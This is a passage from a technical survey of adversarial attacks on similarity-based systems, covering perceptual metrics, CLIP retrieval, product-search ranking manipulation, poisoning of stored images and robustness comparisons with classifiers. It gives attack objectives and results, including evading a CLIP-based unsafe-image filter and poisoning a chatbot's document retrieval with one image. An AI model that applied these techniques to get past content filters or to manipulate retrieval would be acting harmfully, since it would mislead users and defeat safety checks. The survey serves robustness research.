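With a Recall@1 of 42.8%, the detector may still catch some of the other 57.2% of phishing pages, because a page matched to the wrong brand still triggers the alarm if it is close enough to any stored page. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven detectors, including VisualPhishNet, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. When they altered the logos on web pages, the detectors that compare whole screenshots kept raising alarms at a stable rate but had trouble identifying the brand. A logo covers only a small part of the page, though,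 so an attack on every pixel could do more harm.

### Reversing a judgement of visual similarity

A perceptual similarity metric scores how alike two images look to a person. The most widely used one, LPIPS, compares the activations that the two images produce in an image-recognition network and weights them to agree with human judgements. Developers test such metrics with a forced choice, in which people see a reference image and two altered versions of it and pick the version that looks closer to the reference. The metric should pick the same version as the people did.

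This is the triplet from the second section, where x is the reference, x⁺ is the version people prefer and x⁻ is the other version. An attacker can reverse the metric's ranking by changing x⁺ until it is farther from x than x⁻ is, or by changing x, which affects both distances.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, changed x⁺. From 36,344 triplets, they kept the 12,227 on which all the human judges agreed, so that the right answer was clear. Their PGD attack could change each colour value by less than four levels out of 255. They also tried a black-box attack that changes a single pixel of the 64-by-64 image and uses only the metric's scores. The last two columns below give the share of judgements reversed, among triplets where the metric agreed with people before the attack.

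| Metric | Agreement with people (%) | Reversed by PGD (%) | Reversed by one pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 79.7 | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM (local image statistics) | 80.8 | 54 | 18 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4 | 78 | 82 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8 | 88 | 66 |
| DISTS (learned) | 91.3 | 21 | 67 |

LPIPS agrees with people much more often than pixel distance does, but PGD reverses LPIPS's judgements more than three times as often as it reverses those of pixel distance. For LPIPS with AlexNet, the two distances in a triplet differed by a wide margin before the attack, 0.169 on average. On the few triplets where LPIPS already disagreed with people before the attack, the two distances were much closer, and PGD reversed 99% of its judgements.

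Not all learned metrics are this fragile. DISTS is nearly as accurate as the better version of LPIPS and slightly more robust to PGD than pixel distance. It compares global features instead of individual positions and blurs the network's activations, which may average out small scattered changes. But changing one pixel is enough to reverse two thirds of its judgements, so its advantage depends on the attack.

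Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that their perturbations were hard to see, but did not ask the human judges to compare the attacked images. A single altered pixel could well be visible in such a small image.

Newer metrics use embeddings from much larger models. DreamSim joins the embeddings of three: CLIP, OpenAI's model that places images and captions in a common space; OpenCLIP, an open counterpart; and DINO, which handles only images. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, attacked the reference image x and measured how often each metric still agreed with people, in percent:

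| Metric | Clean | L2 0.5 | L2 1 | L2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 |

At radius 0.5, DreamSim is already less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that length spread evenly would change each colour value by only a third of a brightness level. DreamSim, which combines three embeddings, is more accurate than DINO on clean images but much less robust, probably because an attacker can concentrate on whichever part of the joint embedding is easiest to change.

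Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the embedding directly, without using a second image for comparison. With a perturbation radius of 1, they moved 500 photographs to an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from their originals. DreamSim normally gives distances of this size to pictures of visibly different things. An earlier paper from the same group, *R-LPIPS* (2023), reports a similar effect for LPIPS.

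Their alternative metric, LipSim, limits how much the network can amplify any change to its input. Its agreement falls from 85.6% on clean images to 61.8% at radius 3. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked two versions of LipSim at the same radius and found lower agreement, 46.6% and 53.1%. These versions have somewhat different clean scores from those in the original paper, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

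LipSim also comes with a proof of robustness, but the proof leaves a wide range of possible values for accuracy under attack. For the version with 85.6% clean agreement, the proof covers 11.2% of the triplets at a radius of 0.42, while an attack with the larger radius of 0.5 still leaves 82.9% correct.

### General-purpose embeddings in 2025 and 2026

Since 2021, much of the research has moved from embeddings of one kind of object to general-purpose models such as CLIP. The ordinary versions of these models are trained on far more data but are still not robust. In tests by Croce and colleagues, an L∞ attack of 4/255 (about 0.016) reduced DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 0.5%, and CLIP's from 87.2% to zero.

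The same holds for retrieval. Croce and colleagues built a filter for pornographic images that gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled reference images. With CLIP embeddings, the filter recognised 91.6% of the unsafe images. After an attack with a radius of 8/255, it recognised 4.2% and labelled 89.0% as safe. The attacker knew the embedding model but not the reference set, and moved each image towards 16 other safe images. This attack is easier to carry out than the one by Panum and colleagues, which uses the query's nearest neighbour, but its perturbation can be three times as large.

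Model size alone gives limited protection. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that DINOv2, DINO's successor, suffers severe losses in accuracy when retrieving photographs of Oxford landmarks. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 2.5 levels out of 255, roughly the limit that Panum and colleagues used. The largest DINOv2 model was somewhat more robust than the next largest, although it was no better at retrieving clean images.

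Systems that match images with captions have the same weakness. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an attack that perturbs every image in a searchable collection but not the text queries. Against CLIP, its success rate at rank one was 99.4% on COCO and 98.9% on Flickr30K, two standard sets of captioned photographs. An attacker who controls only a few of the images would do less damage.

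These results assume that the attacker has the model. Attacks computed on a different model are weaker, as a comparison of four image-text models in *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) shows. It includes Co-Attack, an established method that perturbs both images and text, with an L∞ radius of 8/255. When the task was to find the caption for an image, the success rates were:

| Measure | Same model (%) | Different model (%) |
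|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 89–98 | 26–65 |
| Recall@10 | 71–93 | 7–36 |

Recall@10 counts a search as correct if a right answer is among the first ten results. So a person who looks through ten results would still find a correct caption in most cases when the attacker had to guess the model. A system that automatically accepts the top result is much more vulnerable.

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a single perturbation that an attacker can reuse on any image. It lowers retrieval accuracy even on models and tasks for which it was not computed. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), the attack instead changed one or two characters of a text query. This moved the query's embedding towards that of an unrelated text, and ordinary CLIP models then returned irrelevant pictures.

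Embeddings can also shift without an attacker. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the models were generally not robust and that accuracy fell in applications that use their embeddings. But such edits are usually much less harmful than an attack. In the VisualPhishNet tests, blurring, darkening, noise and similar changes eliminated at most 6.7% of the correct matches, compared with 22.8% for FGSM.

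The clearest improvement since 2021 is the development of robust versions of general-purpose models. A CLIP model that Croce and colleagues fine-tuned on attacked images still recognised 75.0% of the unsafe images under the attack that left ordinary CLIP with 4.2%. Its accuracy on clean images was 92.2%, slightly higher than ordinary CLIP's. On Flickr30K, a robustly adapted CLIP model in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) kept a Recall@1 of 79.7% under attack when finding captions for images. The radius was 2/255, a little below the 0.01 at which Panum and colleagues' ordinary bird, car and product models had fallen to 4% or less. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but accuracy no longer inevitably collapses at this radius.

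## What an attacker can change and aim for in a similarity system

In most experiments so far, the attacker alters a query until its nearest stored item has the wrong class. This closely resembles an attack on a standard classifier, which takes one input and outputs one class. A similarity system gives an attacker more to tamper with and aim for, because it also has stored items, compared pairs and thresholds, and it may output a ranked list instead of a label.

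### Queries, stored items and pairs

Many online shops let customers search with a photograph. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes how people could manipulate such a search. A seller could alter a product's photo to move it up the results, or alter a rival's photo to move it down. Someone who intercepts customers' searches, such as a dishonest advertising company, could alter the query photo without changing the database.

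In other systems, the attacker can use only one of these routes. In visual place recognition, a robot or car works out its location by searching a database of photographs taken at known locations. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) assumes that the operator builds this database in advance and that nobody else can write to it, so the attacker can alter only the camera image. Changing each colour value in that image by at most 1/255 cut the Recall@1 of two current models from between 69% and 94% to at most 0.2% on four benchmarks.

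An attacker can change a face verification decision by altering either side of the compared pair, because the distance is symmetric, but a change to the stored side also affects every later comparison with it. Suppose the system accepts pairs at a distance of up to 1, and two people's embeddings are 1.8 apart. A stored embedding halfway between them is 0.9 from each, so both people would pass.

A trained standard classifier has no stored items or second input for an attacker to alter. With either kind of model, an attacker may also be able to corrupt the training data. For a metric model, that data can include labels that mark pairs as similar or dissimilar.

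### False matches and false non-matches

A verification system makes a false match when it accepts photos of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two photos of the same person. Impersonators want false matches, and people trying to avoid recognition want false non-matches.

Under a Mahalanobis distance, the accepted inputs fill an ellipsoid around the reference, narrow in the directions that M stretches. With a reference at (0, 0), a threshold of 1 on d²_M, and the matrix diag(1, 100) from the second section, this region is an ellipse that extends 1 unit from the reference along the first feature but only 0.1 along the second.

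| Person and features | Euclidean distance | diag(1, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, (0.5, 0) | Accepted; a change of 0.5 causes rejection | Accepted; a change of 0.09 causes rejection |
| Impostor, (0, 0.3) | Accepted without any attack | Rejected; a change of 0.2 causes acceptance |
| Impostor, (3, 0) | Rejected; a change of 2 causes acceptance | Rejected; a change of 2 causes acceptance |

The learned distance corrects the error on the impostor at (0, 0.3), but it makes a false non-match almost six times as easy to cause. A single robustness figure for a verification system would not show this difference, so evaluators should report false matches and false non-matches separately.

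A two-class classifier such as a spam filter can miss spam or block a genuine message, much as a verification system can accept an impostor or reject the right person. Training sets the classifier's boundary, which is the same for all inputs. A verification system creates a separate acceptance region for each person at enrolment. When the system searches a whole watch list, an impersonator can aim for whichever region is easiest to reach.

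### Moving items up and down a ranking

In a ranked list, an item enters the top k for a query once it is closer to the query than the item currently in k-th place, so the threshold depends on the other stored items. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) uses the same condition for text search, with similarity in place of distance.

An attacker who alters a stored item to move it to the top therefore has to bring it inside an ellipsoid around the query, as in a false match. An attacker who alters the query has to move it across the flat boundaries described in the second section. In the clinic example, making diabetic record C the closest to the new patient requires a change of about 2.1 to C's record, but only 1.19 to the patient's readings. In other cases, the stored item needs the smaller change. In the triplet with embedding distances of 0.5 and 0.8 and stored embeddings 0.6 apart, the other-class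 example has to move 0.3 in embedding space, while the query would have to move 0.325.

Zhou and colleagues call the two versions the candidate attack and the query attack. Each can raise or lower the rank of a stored item c, and each goal is a set of inequalities between distances. Let q be the query, δ the perturbation and x any other stored item. The table gives the inequalities and the results on SOP, a dataset of eBay product photos, at an L∞ radius of 0.01. Ranks are average percentages, from 0 at the top of the list to 100 at the bottom.

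| Attack | Condition for every x | Rank before | After, one target | After, ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, raise | d(q, c + δ) < d(q, x) | 50 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Candidate, lower | d(q, c + δ) > d(q, x) | 1.9 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Query, raise | d(q + δ, c) < d(q + δ, x) | 50 | 4.8 | 25.8 |
| Query, lower | d(q + δ, c) > d(q + δ, x) | 0.5 | 54.9 | 21.9 |

The targets are queries in a candidate attack and stored items in a query attack. A rank is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so the attack adds up the amounts by which the inequalities fail. To raise a candidate, for example, PGD minimises

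Σ_q Σ_x max(0, d(q, c + δ) − d(q, x)).

This is a sum of triplet losses with the margin α set to zero.

The SOP test set has about 60,500 images, so an average rank of 4.8% is roughly 2,900th place, which no customer would see. The candidate attack's 0.0% means 30th place or better on average. At this radius, only the candidate attack raised a random product high enough that a customer might notice it.

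The query attack did worse partly because it had an extra task. Altering a query can disturb the whole list, and a customer who sees unrelated results may become suspicious. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the five best matches near the top. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, the query attack with this term moved a random digit from 50% to 6.3% of the way down the list. Without the term, the digit reached 0.2%, but the five best matches fell to an average rank of 33.6%.

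The handwritten digits were much harder to attack at small radii. At a radius of 0.01, the candidate attack moved an MNIST digit up the ranking only from 50% to 44.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models trained on harder datasets are easier to attack. Image size may also contribute, because an L∞ radius of 0.01 allows an L2 change of up to 0.28 in a 784-pixel digit but 3.9 in a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels.

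An attacker can raise or lower a class in a classifier's ranking by score, just as they can an item in a search engine's results. But the items may belong to people who profit from their rank, while the classes are a fixed part of the model.

### Changing the reference set without retraining

The stored examples are part of a nearest-neighbour rule, so changing them changes the decision boundary immediately. If someone adds a record to the clinic's table with a glucose of 5.5, a heart rate of 74 and the diagnosis "diabetic", its squared learned distance to the new patient is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for A, so the output becomes "diabetic". Deleting record B would change the output for a patient with a glucose of 6.5 and a heart rate of 73 from healthy to diabetic. Neither change affects M. An attacker who wanted to move a standard classifier's boundary would have to corrupt the training data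 before the next round of training, or alter the model itself.

One added item can affect thousands of queries. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used a collection of 5,000 images searched by caption. They altered one image by up to 16/255 per colour value to move its embedding towards the average embedding of 100 captions. With ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and sound in a common space, this image was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. No unaltered image was the top result for more than 102.

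The share of captions for which the correct image ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9% after the attack. The share with the correct image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the added image takes up just one place in the ranking.

The attacker did not need to know the other 4,999 images. ImageBind gives an image and its correct caption an average cosine similarity of only 0.311 (1 would mean the embeddings point in the same direction). The altered image had an average similarity of 0.392 with the captions, so it usually ranked above the correct image.

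The attack was much less effective when the query was an image instead of a caption. In a collection of 200 bird photos, the altered image ranked first for only 5.5% of image queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because embeddings cluster by type of data. The average similarity is 0.292 between two random images but only 0.014 between a random image and a random caption, so an item needs a much higher similarity to an image query to outrank other images.

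An attacker without access to the target model is less certain to succeed. When Zhang and colleagues used other models to compute the altered image, it ranked first for 76.9% of captions with ImageBind but only 0.2% with AudioCLIP.

Collections of scanned documents have the same weakness. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025), all 3,000 altered page images ranked first for the queries they were designed for. One of the three methods altered an area equal to 20% of the page, so some of the changes were easy to see. In *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), a chatbot consults a document collection before it answers, and the attacker optimises a single image both to appear in the search results and to influence the answer.

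### Setting the order of a few items

A seller may care less about reaching the top of the list than about appearing above a particular rival. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, alter the query so that a few chosen products appear in an order the attacker has picked. For the order 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, the objective is the chain

d(q + δ, c₁) < d(q + δ, c₅) < d(q + δ, c₄) < d(q + δ, c₃) < d(q + δ, c₂).

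The loss adds up the violations over all ten pairs of products. A second term keeps the five products near the top, so the customer still sees them.

Some orders are impossible however large the perturbation is. If three embeddings lie on a straight line, the middle one is always closer to the query than at least one of the others, so it can never come last, which rules out two of the six possible orders. With Euclidean distances, each inequality in an order restricts the query's embedding to one side of a flat boundary, and sometimes no point satisfies every inequality.

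Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how many pairs of products ended up in the requested order instead of counting only complete successes. Their score, a rank correlation, converts directly into a percentage of pairs. These are the results on SOP with an L∞ radius of 4/255, where 50% is the starting point:

| Products to reorder | Full knowledge (%) | Attacker sees the top 50 (%) | List no longer than the number of products (%) |
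|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 | 64 | 58 |
| 10 | 67 | 65 | 55 |
| 25 | 58 | 57 | 51 |

In the last two columns, the attacker has no access to the model and can submit 1,000 searches. A pair counts as wrong if either product drops off the visible list, which explains much of the decline when the list is short.

Keeping the products visible also makes the attack less effective when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Without the second term, which keeps the products near the top of the results, the attack put 97% of the pairs among five products in the requested order, but the products' average rank was around 975th. With the term, the products stayed near the top, but only 72% of the pairs were in the requested order.

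The attack had only a modest effect on JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese online retailer. It used 100 searches per query and kept changes to the image within a radius of 1/255, because larger changes tended to push the products off the visible list. On average, 59% of product pairs ended up in the requested order with ten products, and 52% with 25.

### When the attacker sees only the results

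A black-box attacker on a classifier gets a label or a score for each input. A commercial image search usually returns a list of pictures with no labels or distances, so the attacker has no direct measure of progress. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares the results before and after a change to the query. The attack succeeds if the new top 16 contains none of the original top 16. Until then, a graded loss measures progress by giving each original picture still on the list a weight that depends on its old and new places, with about half the total weight on first place.

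Li and colleagues also used the returned lists to train a substitute model, which took 1,111 searches in total, and used its gradients to choose promising changes. The L∞ radius was 0.05, with at most 200 searches per attacked image:

| Collection | Success rate (%) | Average searches | Recall@1 before (%) | Recall@1 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 69.0 | 93 | 61.0 | 16.0 |
| SOP (products) | 90.4 | 35 | 72.4 | 1.6 |
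| In-Shop (clothes) | 91.6 | 35 | 64.2 | 0.8 |

An attack can replace every picture in the list and still leave the new list with correct results. For the birds, the attack failed on 31% of queries, but 56% of queries still had a picture of the right species in the top 16 afterwards. So for at least 25% of queries, the attack counted as a success even though the new list included the right species. This matters less for the products and clothes, where only 6.4% and 4.4% of queries still had a correct picture in the top ten.

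The same caution applies to the best-known result in the paper, a 98% success rate against Microsoft's Bing Visual Search with an average of 33 searches. A search engine that covers much of the web may have thousands of suitable pictures, so its top results can all change without getting worse. The examples in the paper show irrelevant pictures, but the 98% figure does not measure how often the search returned them.

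Results also depend on how much of the list the attacker can see. *SentAttack* (2026) points out that most attacks on text search assume a list of 100 or 1,000 passages, far more than systems that supply passages to a chatbot normally return. It uses lists of ten, searches repeatedly to make up for the missing passages, and reports roughly the same performance as with a long list. A short list therefore slows an attacker down but may not provide much protection.

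### Attacks without class labels, and on new classes

The inequalities above contain no class labels. An attacker can use another image as the target or move the query's embedding away from where it started. Croce and colleagues note that the second type of attack could stop software from tracing an image to its source. Kira and colleagues do need to know which stored photos are correct, but they define these by where the photos were taken, not by class. On two of their four benchmarks, for example, a correct photo is one taken within 25 metres of the query.

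The contrast with classifiers is smaller than it may seem, because an attacker who doesn't know an input's true class can push the input away from the class the classifier predicts. But the altered input must still end up in one of the classifier's classes, whereas an attack on a similarity system can aim for any item or any point in the embedding space.

This also explains why classes absent from training remain open to attack. The network applies the same function to every image, and an attack only needs a direction in which that function amplifies small changes. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the candidate attack on bird species absent from the network's training data. With a radius of 2/255, the attack lowered photos from near the top of the ranking to an average rank of 99.6%. An attacker can also change a classifier's output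 for an unfamiliar species, but the classifier has no correct output for that species even without an attack.

### Corrupted similarity labels

An attacker can also corrupt a learned distance during training by tampering with the pairs it learns from. Ihara Centurion, Mohammadi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Robust Mahalanobis Metric Learning via Geometric Approximation Algorithms*, using an artificial dataset with two features. They drew 100 points from two classes centred 6 units apart horizontally. They added five false points about 100 units to the left, labelled them as one of the classes, and stretched all the data vertically by a factor of 40.

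A good metric should undo the vertical stretch and keep the horizontal differences, which separate the classes. The five false points biased ITML and LMNN towards shrinking the horizontal direction, and both did worse than a method designed to withstand corrupted labels.

ITML learns from pairs, so a few false points can have this effect because each appears in many pairs. The false points make up under 5% of the data, but if their class has 50 genuine points, roughly 17% of its possible same-class pairs (250 of 1,485) join a false point to a genuine one. These pairs raise the average squared horizontal distance within the class from 2 to about 1,700, and the direct way to bring them together is to shrink the horizontal direction. The more resistant method minimises the number of pairs that violate their constraints, so a pair 100 units apart counts no more than one that only just fails.

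Wrong labels can also damage a standard classifier, but each mislabelled record normally adds only one term to the classifier's loss, whereas in metric learning it enters many pairs. The experiment is weak evidence of a practical threat because nobody tried to hide the false points, and a simple outlier check would find points 100 units from the rest.

### Structural differences at a glance

| Feature | Standard classifier | Similarity system |
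|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can alter after training | The input | The query, a stored item or either side of a pair |
| Labels an attacker can corrupt before training | Classes of single records | Classes of records, or similar/dissimilar labels on pairs |
| Wrong-label goal | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | The same, through the nearest stored items |
| Errors at a threshold | Missed detection or false alarm, with one boundary for all inputs | False non-match or false match, with a separate region for each reference |
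| Ranking goals | Raise, lower or reorder a fixed set of classes | Raise, lower or reorder any stored items |
| What a black-box attacker sees | A label or scores | Often an unlabelled list without distances |
| Labels an attack needs | The true class or the model's own output | None; another item or the clean embedding is enough |
| Classes absent from training | No correct output exists | The system handles them, and attacks work on them |
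| Moving the decision boundary after training | Requires retraining or altering the model | Requires only adding, altering or deleting a stored item |

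## Are metric models more fragile than classifiers?

Studies that attack metric models and classifiers in the same way do not show that metric models are more fragile in general. Fragility could come from comparing inputs by distance, from learning the distance, or from using deep features. Simple models that compare inputs by Euclidean distance are about as robust as ordinary networks, and sometimes more so, but learning the distance often removes any advantage. Deep features are fragile in both kinds of model unless the model is trained to resist attacks.

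### Prototype classifiers and networks on MNIST

An early comparison comes from Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked two convolutional networks and three kinds of prototype classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test digits:

- GLVQ learns its prototypes and compares inputs with them by Euclidean distance.
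- GMLVQ also learns the matrix M of a Mahalanobis distance.
- GTLVQ replaces each prototype point with a flat 12-dimensional surface and measures the Euclidean distance from the digit to the surface.

All three use the same training loss, (d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻), where d⁺ and d⁻ are the squared distances to the nearest prototype of the right class and of any wrong class. One of the two networks was trained adversarially with an L∞ radius of 0.3. The table gives accuracy in percent under the most damaging of several attacks on each digit. In the last column, the attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount.

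| Model | Prototypes per class | Clean | L2 1.5 | L∞ 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 99 | 50 | 0 | 73 |
| Adversarially trained network | none | 99 | 52 | 93 | 1 |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83 | 49 | 2 | 64 |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95 | 68 | 5 | 79 |
| GMLVQ | 1 | 88 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GMLVQ | 49 | 93 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95 | 68 | 3 | 80 |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97 | 77 | 4 | 85 |

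At an L2 radius of 1.5, GLVQ with 128 prototypes per class has 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for the ordinary network, which is more accurate on clean digits. GMLVQ's accuracy falls to 3%, from 93% on clean digits.

The ranking depends on the norm. An L∞ radius of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 8.4 in a digit image of 784 pixels, and only the network adversarially trained for that radius withstands it. The other models' accuracy under attack is close to zero at that radius, so the median size of a successful change compares them better. It was 0.19 per pixel for GLVQ with 128 prototypes, 0.12 for the ordinary network and 0.04 for GMLVQ with 49 prototypes. Against changes to a few pixels, the adversarially trained network is the weakest of all the models.

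These accuracies come from attacks with default settings, so the true accuracies may be lower. The measured accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of attack. The adversarially trained network kept at least 94% accuracy under white-box L2 attacks but only 52% under the label-only Boundary Attack. Saralajew and colleagues suspect that the white-box attacks did poorly because the network's gradients are misleading.

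### Why the learned matrix made the difference

Saralajew and colleagues attribute GMLVQ's failure to the space in which training enlarges the margin. GLVQ enlarges it in the input space, which is also where the attacker makes changes, whereas GMLVQ enlarges it after a linear transformation. A large margin in the transformed space may correspond to a tiny one in pixels, as in the worked example in the second section. They add that GMLVQ tends to collapse some dimensions of the data, which helps it generalise but can leave other directions in which a small input change becomes a large one after the transformation.

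The two larger models also differ in their number of prototypes, which Saralajew and colleagues chose so that each model had about a million parameters. GMLVQ's matrix uses 614,656 of these, which leaves fewer for prototypes. But this difference cannot explain the result, because the one-prototype versions show the same gap: learning the matrix raised their clean accuracy from 83% to 88% and lowered their accuracy under attack from 49% to 3%.

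GLVQ and the ordinary network are less closely matched. They differ in depth, training loss and clean accuracy as well as in how they reach a decision, so GLVQ's 18-point lead may not come from comparing by distance.

GTLVQ shows that a learned distance need not be fragile. Its distance to each surface ignores 12 directions and leaves the other 772 unscaled, so moving a digit by some amount can never change that distance by more than the same amount. GMLVQ's matrix has no such limit. Saralajew and colleagues considered a penalty to make the matrix stretch directions more evenly, but the calculation was too numerically unstable for them to train a suitable MNIST model.

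### Nearest neighbours and certified networks

For 1-NN, the exact attack removes the doubt about attack strength. At an L2 radius of 1.5, Wang and colleagues found the following exact accuracies on 1,000 MNIST digits:

| Distance used by 1-NN | Clean (%) | L2 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 96.7 | 47.9 |
| NCA | 97.5 | 16.1 |
| LMNN | 96.8 | 0.0 |
| ITML | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| LFDA | 84.8 | 0.0 |

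Saralajew and colleagues' ordinary network kept at most 50% at the same radius. Plain 1-NN, which involves no training, is therefore about as robust as that network, while 1-NN with any of the four learned distances is much less robust.

Wang and colleagues also compared Mahalanobis 1-NN with two kinds of certified network. The first were ordinary networks certified with CROWN, which computes bounds on a network's outputs. The second used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. Smoothing made the networks more robust but raised their clean error. ARML, a Mahalanobis distance that Wang and colleagues trained to resist perturbation, had no higher clean error than earlier metric learning methods.

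This comparison favours 1-NN in two ways. The certified error is exact for 1-NN but may overstate a network's error under attack, so a network with a higher certified error might be just as robust. Matching the clean error of earlier metric methods is also a modest standard, because ARML misclassifies 2.4% of clean MNIST digits, compared with about 1% for the network of Saralajew and colleagues.

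Being easier to certify is still a practical advantage. In 2022, the Euclidean prototype classifier of Voráček and Hein had the best L2 guarantees on MNIST of any deterministic method, which excludes randomized smoothing. They also measured the attacker's budget in LPIPS distance on CIFAR-10. With that budget, their prototype classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 40.5% and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 9.8% under attack, according to Khan and colleagues. Measuring the budget in LPIPS favors the prototype classifier, which uses LPIPS to make its decisions, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker whose budget is measured in pixel distance.

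### Kernel machines with and without a learned distance

Kernel machines fall between the two families. They compute a score for each class, as a standard classifier does, but they get it by comparing the input with every stored training example:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

A kernel machine scores an input x by summing αᵢK(x, xᵢ) over the training examples xᵢ, with the weights αᵢ chosen in training. The kernel K shrinks with distance, as in the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖/σ), so nearby examples count most. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues attacked kernel machines and neural networks with the same white-box methods. On FashionMNIST (clothes), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits), the kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary networks as the perturbation radius grew.

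Some differences are very large. On KMNIST, at an L∞ radius of 40/255, a Gaussian kernel machine with a logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, while two adversarially trained networks kept 28.0% and 20.1%. But the networks were trained at a radius of only 16/255. Comparing inputs with stored examples by Euclidean distance also cannot be the main reason for the 73.4%, because two other Gaussian kernel machines do the same and kept just 12.5% and 16.2%. Those two differ from the first mainly in their training loss and settings. The logistic models also had lower clean accuracy than almost all the others.

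The study also includes a direct test of learning the distance. A recursive feature machine replaces the Euclidean distance in the kernel with a Mahalanobis distance. It alternates between fitting the weights αᵢ and updating the matrix:

M ← average over training examples of ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

This gives the most weight to directions in which the output already changes fastest, which are the directions an attacker would choose. Where the update improved clean accuracy, the version with M fixed to the identity was often more robust, clearly so on KMNIST and QMNIST, while the two versions were close on FashionMNIST. More rounds of updating reduced robustness further, but the learned version was still almost always more robust than a fully connected network.

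The results for colour photographs are less consistent. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a recursive feature machine was the most robust model. Learning M raised accuracy there by 20 percentage points, which resembles NCA's result on the Splice table. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues describe kernel machines as consistently more robust than networks, but also report that a small convolutional network did equally well under L2 attacks and better under L∞ attacks.

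Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were developed for neural networks and may overstate the robustness of kernel machines. They checked the results with a black-box attack and found no sign of misleading gradients in these models. The same check did reveal misleading gradients in an approximate version of the Laplacian kernel machine that uses random features.

### Three decision rules on two embeddings

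Khan and colleagues separate the effect of the decision rule from that of the features. They trained two convolutional embedding networks, one normally and one with the Lipschitz penalty described in the second section, for each of three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. They then froze each network and put three decision rules, or heads, on top of it: the linear layer from the network's own training, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a wide margin between classes, and GLVQ with one prototype per class.

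The MNIST results show the effect of each choice. The last column gives the mean L2 perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

| Embedding | Head | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Linear | 98.2 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary | SVM | 98.3 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary | Prototype | 97.8 | 1.57 |
| Lipschitz-trained | Linear | 98.4 | 1.79 |
| Lipschitz-trained | SVM | 98.5 | 1.79 |
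| Lipschitz-trained | Prototype | 98.1 | 2.93 |

On MNIST, replacing the linear head with prototypes multiplies the required perturbation by 1.7 on the ordinary embedding and by 1.6 on the Lipschitz-trained one. Switching from the ordinary embedding to the Lipschitz-trained one multiplies it by 2.0 for the linear and SVM heads and by 1.9 for prototypes. The two effects are therefore largely independent, and the embedding matters slightly more. Khan and colleagues call the head the dominant factor, which fits their results on the colour datasets better than those on MNIST.

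The results under PGD are similar. At an L∞ radius of 0.20, the prototype head on the Lipschitz-trained embedding keeps 52.9% accuracy on MNIST, while all three heads on the ordinary embedding fall to almost zero. Under the single-step FGSM, the best combination of head and embedding keeps about 81% at the same radius, so testing with FGSM alone would greatly overestimate its robustness.

The gains are smaller and less regular on colour images:

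| Dataset | Prototype head, ordinary embedding | Prototype head, Lipschitz-trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 0.387 | 0.414 |

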